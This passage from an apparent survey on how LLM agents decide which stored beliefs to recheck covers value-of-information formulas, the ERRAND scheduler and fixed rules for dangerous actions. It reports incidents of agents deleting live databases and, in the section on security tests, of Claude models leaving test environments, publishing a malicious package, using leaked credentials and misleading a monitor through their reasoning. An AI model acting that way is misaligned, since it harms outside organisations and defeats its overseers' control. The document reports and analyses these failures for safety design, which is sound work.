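ERRAND, the scheduling program whose simulated delivery agent appeared earlier, runs alongside the language model and combines the decay formula with the losses at stake. Wu and colleagues designed it to collect free evidence before spending its budget on more. Whenever a delivery takes the agent past a site, ERRAND compares what the agent observes there with the stored items. This keeps items on busy routes up to date and leaves the budget for facts about sites the agent rarely passes.

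For the remaining items, ERRAND estimates what an answer would be worth. Using a false item causes a loss ℓ, and withholding a true item forgoes a gain g. If q is the probability that the item is false, the expected loss is qℓ if the agent uses it and (1 − q)g if the agent withholds it. An agent that can't check will accept the smaller of these losses, so that is what a perfect check would save:

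value of resolving the doubt = min(qℓ, (1 − q)g).

Rechecking has no value when the item is certainly true or certainly false, because the agent already knows whether to use it. In between, the value rises to a single peak at q = g/(g + ℓ), where the two losses are equal.

This is the expected value of perfect information for a choice between two actions. For the migration's backup check, where ℓ is 862 and g is 138, the formula gives the earlier values of 862p and 138(1 − p), and the expected value peaks at the 13.8% threshold. ERRAND adds a way to derive the probability from elapsed time.

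An answer is worth more if it will last. After a check, the doubt starts again near zero and grows. If q* is the level of doubt at which the agent would stop using the item, the answer remains useful for

τ = ln(q∞ / (q∞ − q*)) / (λ + μ).

If q∞ is below q*, the doubt never reaches q*, and τ is infinite. ERRAND multiplies the value of resolving the doubt by how often the agent uses the item, and by τ or the time left in the run, whichever is shorter. It applies a discount for location and divides by the number of actions the check would take.

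Suppose ℓ is 30 and g is 10, so q* is 25%. With both flip rates at 0.02 per day, an answer lasts 25 × ln(0.50/0.25), or about 17 days. An item the agent last verified ten days ago has a 16.5% chance of being false, so resolving the doubt is worth 0.165 × 30 ≈ 4.9 per use. If the agent uses the item once every five days, it will use it about 3.5 times in those 17 days. The check is then worth about 17 in total, or 8.6 per minute if it takes two minutes and there is no discount for location. The total is approximate because it applies today's value of 4.9 to every future use.

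Whether 8.6 per minute is enough depends on what else the agent could do with the time. ERRAND therefore sets a threshold that a check must meet. The threshold rises while the agent is using its whole allowance and falls when there is allowance left over, but never below a set minimum. If no check meets the threshold, the agent carries on with its deliveries, even if that leaves part of its budget unused.

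### What the scheduler achieved

Without maintenance, the Qwen3-8B agent had a success rate of 85.8% on items that still held but 6.3% on items that had flipped, so it had a lot to gain from maintenance. Wu and colleagues excluded the first 300 of its 2,000 steps from the results.

The main comparison allowed up to 12 checks per hundred steps. The success rate is the share of all relevant steps that went well, whether or not the agent used a stored item.

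| How the agent chose what to recheck | Success |
|---|---|
| It never rechecked | 51.1% |
| At random | 60.8% |
| Two items at a time, by the clock | 61.4% |
| The item most likely to be stale ("eager") | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

Even random checks helped. The eager agent always checked the most doubtful item, but it did hardly better than the random agent. ERRAND's ten-point lead came from choosing better checks with a similar budget.

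With no cap on checks, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checking and succeeded 71.4% of the time. The eager agent used 70.7% of its steps for checking and succeeded 67.4% of the time.

A badly timed check can leave an agent with an outdated belief. For example, the type of fuse that a device needed changed at step 641. The eager agent had checked the type at step 503, before the change, and its delivery failed at step 720. ERRAND's agent went to the same site at step 690 to check something else, learned the new fuse type while it was there, and delivered successfully at step 722. ERRAND was partly lucky, since it had judged that a separate check of the fuse was not worth making.

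Wu and colleagues also tested an agent that knew exactly which items were stale and ignored them. It succeeded on 53.8% of steps, less than the agent that checked at random. An agent usually needs the new value to complete a delivery, so knowing that the old one is wrong isn't enough.

They then removed parts of ERRAND one at a time. Ranking items by age alone lowered success by 6.6 percentage points, though with three runs the 95% interval just includes zero. Ranking by the probability of staleness alone lowered it by 5.3 points, and assuming that facts never flip back lowered it by 5.0. Updating the probabilities in the same way whether a check confirmed or refuted an item caused the largest loss, 13.0 points. A scheduler with sensible priorities but bad probabilities therefore did worse than one that ranked by age alone.

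### Change rates have to be learned

The decay formula depends on accurate rates. In a second simulated world, of software tools, Wu and colleagues compared ERRAND with a calendar that set the time between checks from published estimates of how long such facts last. The calendar did almost as well as ERRAND when the world changed slowly, with 68.3% success against 69.7%. With change ten times faster, the calendar fell to 46.7%, while ERRAND stayed at 67.5% without being given the new rate. Eager rechecking, which used no calendar, scored 62.5% in the fast world, so a schedule based on the wrong rates can be worse than no schedule.

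In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) measured change rates in a real system, the official registry of the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is a standard through which agents find and call outside tools, and the registry lists servers that offer them. Bharti followed the entries for 19,099 servers over 89 days. Of the entries with enough observations, 75% never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

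An average rate is misleading when changes are concentrated in a few entries. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If every entry had that chance of changing each day, 36% would have changed at least once within 30 days. The measured share was only 11.9%, because many of the daily changes were to entries that had already changed. An agent that applied the average to every entry would overestimate the chance that most entries had changed and underestimate it for the few that change often.

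Learning a rate for each entry helps, but only up to a point. Among entries present throughout, 13.8% of those whose descriptions had changed in the first half of the period changed in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the rest. Rechecking the 5% of entries with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known entries whose descriptions changed next, because few entries had any past changes to learn from. It would also have missed every new entry, and new entries accounted for about half of those that changed. New entries changed most in their first weeks, so the beliefs with the shortest records were also the most likely to need rechecking.

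Bharti instead recommends having a program store a short digital fingerprint of each description, compare it with the current description's fingerprint, and order a full review only when the two differ. A regular sweep of the whole registry covers what this misses. Reviewing all 19,000 entries every week would mean about 2,700 a day. Fingerprinting works well when detecting a change is much easier than judging what it means, as it is with text. An agent could monitor a configuration file in the same way, but not a customer's address.

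Dates can also mislead, because a recent check is reassuring only if the evidence behind it was recent too. Bharti runs a scanner that uses a language model to judge the descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts were about text that the registry no longer published. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry dates. About half of the 747 had been out of date from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

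### What age leaves out

A belief's age does not measure how much depends on it. The stored shipping address is sixty days old whichever parcel the agent sends, but only the valuable parcel justifies asking the customer. In the migration, the log path may have been in memory for months, while the backup ran last night. An agent that rechecks its oldest belief first would check the log path, where a check is worth nothing, and leave the backup until last. Dates may not influence what an agent checks anyway, since Nakayashiki found that showing models the date of each memory's latest source record did not clearly change what they checked.

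ERRAND avoids the first of these problems by including losses and gains, but its experiments barely test that part of the method. A wrong belief led to a failed step, after which the agent could carry on with the next task, and acting on a stale item could never destroy a database. The success rate also counts every relevant step equally, so the results can't show whether ERRAND would protect the few beliefs on which a very large loss depends.

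The simulated worlds were also unusually simple. Most items depended on a single fact that switched between two states, and the designers had linked each item to the fact that determined it. Real agents must often work out what to check. The results also come from small models. With an even smaller model, of about 4 billion parameters, ERRAND's lead over eager rechecking fell from 10.0 points to 2.1. The lead might be larger or smaller with a current frontier model.

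Wu and colleagues tested only knowledge given to the agent by others. They expect that what an agent learns on its own routes will stay partly up to date without deliberate checks, because the agent tends to pass the same places again. ERRAND chose every deliberate check by arithmetic, without the language model, so its success does not show that an LLM agent could choose as well by its own judgement.

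## Recheck every premise of a dangerous action

The methods so far all depend on estimates of how likely a belief is to be false, how much it matters or how fast it goes stale. If the agent makes those estimates itself, a false belief can lead it to skip the check that would expose the error. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will estimate the loss from deleting it at near zero and conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. Calculating more carefully won't fix this, because the estimates themselves are wrong.

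A fixed rule avoids this by tying the check to the kind of action. Before deleting stored data, for example, the agent must confirm what the data belongs to, however sure it already is. To apply the rule, the agent or the software around it only has to recognise that a command deletes data. Such rules suit actions that nobody can undo and actions that affect outsiders, because the person who set the task can't easily correct a mistake in either.

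### Rules in use

The most familiar rule is to confirm before deleting. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, makes people confirm that they want to delete a project on its dashboard, then waits 48 hours before deleting it, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. The delay gives someone time to notice a mistake and undo it, though it isn't itself a check.

In a dry run, a program lists what a command would change without changing anything, so an agent can check whether a deletion would remove old log files or the customer database. Some coding tools also reject an edit to a file that the agent hasn't opened in the current session, so the agent can't rely on an old memory of the contents.

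Other rules prevent the agent from taking the dangerous action. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live data in 2025, the company's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases (Fortune, 2025). He also promised a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

Users can remove such protection themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that a developer, Grigorev, lost the live version of a website along with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led his agent to mistake the real system for duplicates it could delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had removed the safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

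### The rules at PocketOS

The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026 apparently had written instructions, according to Gizmodo, never to guess and never to run destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. (Git is a program that tracks changes to code.) The agent guessed anyway, and by its own later account, it hadn't read Railway's documentation on how storage volumes work across environments.

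Neither instruction was a good rule. An agent can obey "never guess" only if it recognises when it is guessing, and that takes the same judgement that had already failed. The other instruction named git commands, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface (API). The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry adds that the access token had broad permissions. A more useful rule would have been to list every service that uses a volume before deleting it, because that list would have included the live system.

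Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions covered only the dashboard. Tom's Hardware quotes the company's admission that a deletion through the API ran immediately and could not be undone. Railway has since extended the delay to the API, where it applies whether or not a model follows its instructions.

### Security tests that reached real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more persistent false premise. In four incidents, the company's Claude models got into real organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's system. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

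The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing everything it could reach as a simulation in its written reasoning. This was true where the model started but false once it reached the internet, much like a stale belief. To find out how clear the evidence had been, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to separate instances of the same model, without the earlier context. They classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated the output as coming from a real system in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address whether the system was real for 27%. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

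Mythos 5 then published a malicious package in the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all of them security companies' scanners. One scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

A rule requiring the model to test whether its surroundings were real might not have prevented this. In another incident, an unreleased research model ran such tests and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It read 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate instance read 66% of it that way. When Anthropic replayed this stretch of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. In the original run, it then broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped only when it recognised a real company's name.

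Mythos 5 might have acted the same way even if it had read its situation correctly. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, with added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the permitted environment about 45% of the time, as often as without the added evidence. Evidence that leaves the action unchanged has no value, as the proof about fixed actions showed. The model abandoned that route only when a tool output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet.

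Anthropic at first took the model's stated belief largely at face value. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, though the evidence about what the model represented internally is weak. If the reasoning was biased, the case for fixed rules is stronger, because the same bias would affect the model's judgement of whether it needs to check.

The models' belief that they were in a simulation explains only two of the four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the network could reach it and its name nearly matched the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also took outside machines for part of the exercise, without calling them simulated. These two models needed to check whether they had permission. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether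 it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

Replays of the Opus 4.7 incident show how important it is to identify the right premise to recheck. The model engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing an established business. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the figure to 23%, and a note from the operator lowered it to zero.

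A rule to touch only the systems named in the task would have applied to all four incidents, whatever the models believed about their surroundings. Anthropic inserted a reminder of this kind into Mythos 5's run. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed it. A rule stated once at the start of a task that lasts many hours may therefore have little effect by the time it is needed.

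Software can apply a rule just before an agent acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a mode in which a classifier screens each proposed action before it runs. Anthropic estimates that this would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the classifier's instructions allow ordinary hacking exercises. A different monitor, which also read Mythos 5's reasoning, flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Whoever enforces a rule should therefore judge the action without seeing the agent's justification for it.

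The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay within four turns of finding that its target machine was gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

### What checklists did in surgery

Surgeons have long used fixed checks, with mixed results. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. During these pauses, team members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies, even if everyone is sure of them.

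Among 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the list, 1.5% died and 11.0% had complications. Among 3,955 treated afterwards, 0.8% died and 7.0% had complications. The study had no randomised control group, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found much smaller improvements when they compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted checklists. Each period covered more than 100,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have had a modest benefit but are very unlikely to have halved deaths.

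One explanation is that staff did not really carry out the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, at 98% or more after June 2010. The Hospitalist reported remarks by Leape, who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, under the title *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list for only 39% of operations, and where the odds of death fell only for those patients. They add that selection probably explains much of this difference. For example, teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger.

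Training may also matter. Haynes and colleagues told each hospital where its practice fell short, visited every site and helped to train the staff. Ontario required no formal team training, although most of its hospitals ran some educational programme. Staff in the 2009 study also knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish it, while the Ontario study included nearly every hospital in the province.

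There was also less harm to prevent in Ontario, because about 61% of the operations there were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10% in the 2009 study. Even in the 2009 study, the fall in the death rate at the hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant.

Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) reviews 25 studies and finds no consistent improvement in adverse events after surgery. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* (2022) associates a heart-surgery checklist with a 62% reduction in deaths. It also cites an Italian study in which deaths within 90 days fell by 27% but deaths within 30 days did not change.

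In the 2009 study, the list did change staff behaviour. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and the share for whom staff took all six measured safety steps rose from 34% to 57%. A list probably helps most where people had been skipping important steps, and least where they already took those steps or now tick the box without looking.

Software can stop an agent from ticking off a check it hasn't done by refusing to run a deletion until the agent has fetched the list of services that use the volume, but it can't ensure that the agent reads the list correctly. People who approve an agent's actions are more like the staff in Ontario, because someone who has approved fifty harmless commands today may well approve the next one without reading it. A rule that requires approval for every action could therefore protect less than one that requires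 it only for deletions.

### When information value supports a rule

Expected value of information can justify a fixed rule of always checking. Suppose deleting the wrong volume would cost a company 100,000 and a reliable check of the target costs 5. If p is the probability that the target is wrong, the check is worth 100,000p, which is more than it costs when p is above one in 20,000. An agent can rarely be that sure of its target, so it has little reason to estimate p each time.

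Suppose the agent instead checks only the one deletion in ten that looks most doubtful. It then saves an average of 4.50 per deletion, but any wrong target among the other nine costs 100,000. Selective checking beats the rule only if it lets through fewer than one wrong deletion in about 22,000 (100,000 divided by 4.50). A very good agent might manage this, but its owner would need a record of many thousands of deletions to confirm it.

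The same reasoning limits the rule to dangerous actions. If a 48-hour delay reduces the loss from a wrong deletion to 500, the check is worth making only when p is above 1%. A selective agent might then reasonably skip many checks.

Rechecking all four of the migration's assumptions can gain at most 62.48, and checking the log path and the speed gain adds nothing to that total. If each check costs 10, checking all four leaves a net gain of at most 22.48, while checking only the backup and the report leaves up to 42.48. If each check costs more than 15.62, a company does worse by checking all four than by checking none.

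Users dislike interruptions too, and this can influence how developers train a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees had found much more usable. That version's training penalized unnecessary questions and left out a set of exercises that included rewards for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

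### Premises that no list foresaw

A rule covers only the cases its writers anticipated. In the July 2026 accident, a database tool emptied the live database although Claude Opus 5 had issued no deletion command, so a rule about deletion commands would not have applied. A broader rule that the agent must confirm which database a tool is about to write to would have caught the mistake, but it would also require far more checks.

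Designers can instead list what the agent may do and block or question everything else, as with the rule to touch only the systems named in the task. This covers dangers nobody foresaw, but it also stops a lot of harmless work.

The surgical checklist leaves room for concerns it doesn't list. Before the first cut, the surgeon reviews any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthesia staff raise any concerns specific to the patient. Similarly, before deleting anything, an agent could be required to state what else must be true. But it would need good judgement to answer well, and a fixed rule is supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

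## Can checks be valued one at a time, and at what cost?

Most of the methods so far score each belief separately, and the agent checks the one that scores highest. Decision analysts recalculate after every check, but they usually value each check as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This shortcut, called one-step valuation, can mislead because the value of a check often depends on which other checks the agent makes.

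### Checks that overlap

In the migration example, a perfect check of the backup is worth 43.1 and a perfect check for a running report is worth 30.4. These add up to 73.5, but an agent that makes both checks gains only 62.48. The difference of 11.02 comes from the 1% of cases in which the backup is bad and a report is running, where migrating loses 1,102 on average. Either check alone would prevent that loss, so adding the two values counts it twice.

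The overlap also appears when the agent checks one assumption after the other. Once it has confirmed the backup, the report check is worth 20.4 instead of 30.4, and the total is again 43.1 + 0.95 × 20.4 = 62.48.

The order of checks also matters when they cost something. If each costs 10, one-step valuation ranks the backup check first, with a net value of 33.1 against 20.4 for the report. But whichever check comes first, the second is worth making only if the first brings good news. After bad news, the agent waits and saves the second fee. Checking the report first saves that fee four times as often, because bad news about the report is four times as likely as bad news about the backup.

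Backup first: 62.48 − 10 − 0.95 × 10 = 42.98

Report first: 62.48 − 10 − 0.80 × 10 = 44.48

The best plan therefore starts with the check that is worth less on its own. The mistake is small here, at 1.5 units, and an agent that can make only one check should still choose the backup.

### Checks that are valuable only together

Suppose a new program works only if two settings match. Each setting is equally likely to be "old" or "new", independently of the other. Installing the program gains 10 if the settings match and loses 10 if they differ, while doing nothing gains 0. Checking one setting alone is worth nothing, because the other is still equally likely to match or not, so installing still gains 0 on average. An agent that checks both can install the program only when they match, which is worth 0.50 × 10 = 5. If each check reduces the gain by 1, an agent that uses one-step valuation checks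 nothing and misses a net gain of 3. Ask2Decide, a benchmark for LLM agents, includes facts that matter only jointly.

Weak evidence can have the same effect. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, describe a choice between two equally likely labels. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and leaving the item unlabelled earns 0. Two independent tests each have a 75% chance of being right. Labelling after one test earns an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, no more than leaving the item unlabelled, so one test alone adds no value. An agent that runs both tests and labels the item only when they agree earns an average of 9/16 × 1 − 1/16 × 3 = 6/16.

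The quick backup test can behave in this way, because a single run is worth nothing once its false-alarm rate passes about 26%. Suppose the rate is 30% and the agent runs the test twice, with independent errors. Two alarms raise the chance of a bad backup from 5% to about 27%, well past the 13.8% threshold, so the agent waits. The pair of tests is worth

0.05 × 0.80² × 862 − 0.95 × 0.30² × 138 ≈ 15.8.

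The errors do have to be independent. An agent that runs the same faulty script twice will probably get the same false alarm twice.

Straub and colleagues note that the information value of a group of checks can be smaller or larger than the sum of its members' values. One-step valuation, which values each check as if the agent would act right after it, can make an agent stop checking too early, but not too late. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever this method recommends another check, the best plan also includes at least one more, because making the check and then acting already beats acting now. They say the method often makes agents stop far too early, because it commonly takes more than one piece of evidence to change a decision.

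### Weitzman's search rule

For one kind of search, a simple ranking gives the best plan. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, independent of the others, and costs a fee to open. Pandora can open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

Each box has a reservation price z, the reward in hand at which she would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. If there are no delays, z solves

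fee = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is the reward in the box. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop once her best reward exceeds the price of every closed box. Each price depends only on its own box, so she never has to compare whole plans.

The resulting order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Weitzman also includes delays and interest, which do not change the order. Without them, alpha is worth 62.5 on its own and omega 28. The reservation prices are

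Alpha: 0.50 × (100 − z) = 15, so z = 70

Omega: 0.20 × (240 − z) = 20, so z = 140.

The company should develop omega first, because that gives an expected 78, compared with 75 if it starts with alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that if the company starts with alpha, it will want to try omega next whatever it finds, so alpha's result can't save it a fee. But if it starts with omega and succeeds, it can skip alpha.

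The report check comes first in the migration for a similar reason. It is more likely to find a problem that makes the other check unnecessary. When independent premises must all hold and the agent will stop checking as soon as one fails, it should start with the premise that has the highest probability of failing relative to the cost of checking it.

Weitzman's rule depends heavily on its assumptions. Its ranking can fail when the verification budget is tight. For example, if the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. The ranking can also fail when rewards are correlated, because opening one box then changes what Pandora should expect from the others.

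Pandora's problem also assumes that she cannot take a box unopened, whereas an agent can always act on a belief it hasn't checked. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that both the best order and the stopping rule can change if she can take a box unopened. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best order changes. One action is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and another is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with equal probability in each case. A third has a known value. For a fee of 0.2, the agent can learn the true value of either uncertain action. If the known value is 0, it should check the first action first, for an expected value of 1.05 against 1.01. If the known value is 1, it should check the second first, for 1.20 against 1.14. Only the known value differs between the two cases, so no fixed score for each check could produce both orders.

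### How hard it is to find the best plan

Where no simple ranking works, the agent has to compare whole plans. Krause and Guestrin studied how much computation this takes and found efficient methods for uncertain quantities that form a chain, where each quantity depends directly only on its neighbours, such as the temperature in a room from hour to hour. These methods find both the best set of observations and the best plan for choosing each observation in light of earlier results.

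The problem becomes much harder in slightly richer models, such as naive Bayes, where one hidden cause produces several symptoms that are independent once the cause is known. Krause and Guestrin proved that even computing the decision value of a given set of observations in such a model is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle. No efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Choosing the best set can be harder still in polytrees, a broader class of networks without loops.

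The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. Four yes-or-no checks have 16 possible sets of results, while forty have about a trillion. There are also 658,008 ways to choose five checks out of forty. But the proofs concern worst cases, and an agent with a short list, like the one for the migration, can compare every plan.

### When the greedy choice is nearly the best

With a longer list, an agent can choose greedily by making the check with the highest immediate value, looking at the result and choosing again. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a condition under which this works well. A measure of benefit is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of any given check never rises as more results come in. If the expected benefit is also never negative, a greedy agent with k checks gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best plan with k checks would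 achieve.

The figure comes from bounding the gap between the greedy agent's benefit and the best plan's. At any point, carrying out all k of the best plan's checks would close this gap. No check gains value as results come in, so the most useful next check must close at least 1/k of the gap on average. After k checks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

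The guarantee is weaker when the agent's estimates are approximate. If the agent always picks a check with at least half the benefit of the best one available, it still gets at least 39% of the best plan's benefit. The condition also saves computation, because a check's current benefit can't be higher than an old estimate of it. The agent can therefore skip recalculating any check whose old estimate is below another check's current benefit. This made the greedy method roughly 4 to 40 times faster in Golovin and Krause's tests on choosing sensors.

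Decision value often violates the condition. In the example of the two settings, the second check is worth nothing at first and 5 after the agent has made the first. The migration violates it too. If the agent learns that the speed gain is low, the value of the report check rises from 30.4 to 46.4, because migrating during a report would then do more harm. The greedy agent still gains the full 62.48 from its two checks in the migration, but without the condition its choices have no general guarantee. Golovin and Krause prove that some such problems are very hard even to approximate.

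A point in favour of information gain is that *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a guarantee for choosing sets of observations by how much information they provide. However, much of that information may be irrelevant to the decision.

### Measuring progress towards a decision

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that choosing tests to rule out as many faults as possible can be wasteful. In their example, applied to 100 possible faults, all the faults are equally likely, each has its own test, and 99 call for the same repair. A technician who follows this strategy has no reason to prefer one test to another, and may need about 50 tests on average. A single test for the fault that calls for a different repair would show which repair to make.

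Their remedy is to link every two possibilities that call for different actions, and to weight each link by the product of the two probabilities. A test result cuts a link when it rules out at least one of its two possibilities, and the agent picks the test that it expects to cut the most weight. The total weight cut is adaptive submodular, although decision value is not.

In the two-settings example, the possibilities are old-old, new-new, old-new and new-old. Each matching pair is linked to each mismatched pair, which makes four links. If the agent learns that the first setting is "new", only the link between new-new and new-old remains. The first check therefore cuts three quarters of the weight, even though its one-step decision value is zero, and the agent goes on to make the second check.

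In many decisions, more than one action would be good enough. A robot can press a button without knowing exactly where the button is. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to such cases. The agent tests until a single action would succeed in every remaining possibility. In the migration, it would check the backup and the report but never the log path or the speed gain.

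*Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* (Chen, Javdani and colleagues, 2015) introduced a faster version that also accepts actions within a chosen distance of the best. It was tested on locating objects by touch, learning people's preferences, managing wildlife and studying economic choices, and did significantly better than one-step valuation in most settings.

The guarantees for these methods are loose. With 100 equally likely possibilities, the bound from Golovin and colleagues allows an average testing cost of about ten times the minimum. The methods also solve a slightly different problem from expected value of information. They minimise the testing cost of reaching an action that is safe in every remaining possibility, without weighing that cost against the benefit of safety. An agent that used them would check the backup even if the chance of a problem were one in a million.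 In this respect they are closer to the fixed rules for dangerous actions.

*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) deals with noisy tests, which may leave an agent unsure even after it has run all of them.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out which check to make also takes time and money. A computation can improve a decision even though, unlike a check, it brings in no new evidence about the world. According to Hay and colleagues, Matheson pointed out in 1968 that an agent could therefore choose computations by their information value. In the same year, I. J. Good proposed using the idea to control the search for moves in chess. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that make the best possible decision about how much to think before acting.

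Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea further around 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

In the migration where each check costs 10 units, finding the better order gains 1.5 units. If that takes a language model call costing 2 units, the agent should start with the backup and accept the small loss.

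But it took a calculation to learn that the better order is worth only 1.5. To decide whether a calculation is worthwhile, an agent must estimate its value. That estimate also takes computation, so the agent must decide whether the estimate is worthwhile, and so on without end. Treating the choice of computations as a separate planning problem doesn't end the regress, because solving that problem can take more work than the original decision.

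In practice, the agent has to stop at some level and follow a rule without questioning it. The rule doesn't have to be perfect. Its designer can test it on many past decisions, and the agent can then apply it without repeating the analysis.

Hay and colleagues also prove that if every step costs the same, the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. For the migration, with a value of 62.48 and a cost of 10, the average is at most about 6.2 steps. A single run can go over this limit, for example when noisy results keep cancelling each other out. An agent may therefore sensibly spend more on a decision than the decision was worth, since the money already spent is gone whatever it does next.

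### Practical shortcuts

One solution is to do the difficult reasoning in advance. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes the solutions to such planning problems as strategies that a person could use. A company could likewise work out once that its agents should always list the services that use a volume before deleting it, so that they don't have to repeat the analysis for each deletion. ERRAND similarly ranks checks with a formula, without calling the language model.

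Quick screens can also remove much of the work. If the value of perfect information is below the cost of every available check, the agent should act without checking. It can also skip checking any belief that could not change the choice, such as the log path or the speed gain in the migration.

To test whether a belief could change the choice, the agent has to vary the other facts too. In the two-settings example, an agent that varied one setting and averaged over the other would find that installing was always worth 0, and would wrongly drop both settings as candidates for checking.

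For the beliefs that remain, the agent can look a short way ahead by valuing checks in pairs as well as singly. With 20 possible checks, this means valuing 190 pairs in addition to the 20 single checks. This is enough to find the value of checking both settings or running the weak backup test twice. Valuing every set of three would add 1,140 calculations, and would find cases in which two checks are worthless without a third. Hay and colleagues suggest a compromise for problems in which each computation affects the value of only one action. Their "blinkered" policy looks further ahead, but only at computations about the same action. AMV-Guard, a system that decides whether an agent can act on a stored memory, provides a test of looking two steps ahead.

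### How much lookahead does a real agent need?

Experiments outside LLM agents suggest that the benefit of the best plan over greedy choice varies a lot. Krause and Guestrin compared the two on several datasets. When the task was to choose which hours of the day to measure a building's temperature, the best plan reduced uncertainty by only a few percent more, and with many measurements the two methods chose almost the same hours. When the task was to choose which questions to ask an expert about the boundaries of certain DNA regions, the best plan led to 25% fewer classification errors after six questions.

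A direct test would use records of real agent tasks that show which beliefs the agent held, which were false, how much damage each error caused and what resources each check used. For tasks with few enough beliefs, researchers could compute the best plan and compare it with one-step and two-step valuation, counting each method's own computing against it. The results would probably depend on how often facts matter only in combination and how often an agent has several weak checks for the same belief. If most tasks resemble the migration, where a single false premise is enough to ruin the action, one-step valuation may do almost as well as the best plan.

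Errors in the probabilities may matter more than lookahead, so the comparison should include them too. In the migration, starting with the wrong check loses 1.5 units, while the earlier mistake of estimating the chance of a bad backup at 5% instead of 1% lost 13.8 units.

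## Can a language model supply the probabilities and losses?

The probabilities and losses in the migration example were given. An LLM agent would usually have to estimate them, and an error in either can make it skip a check it needs.

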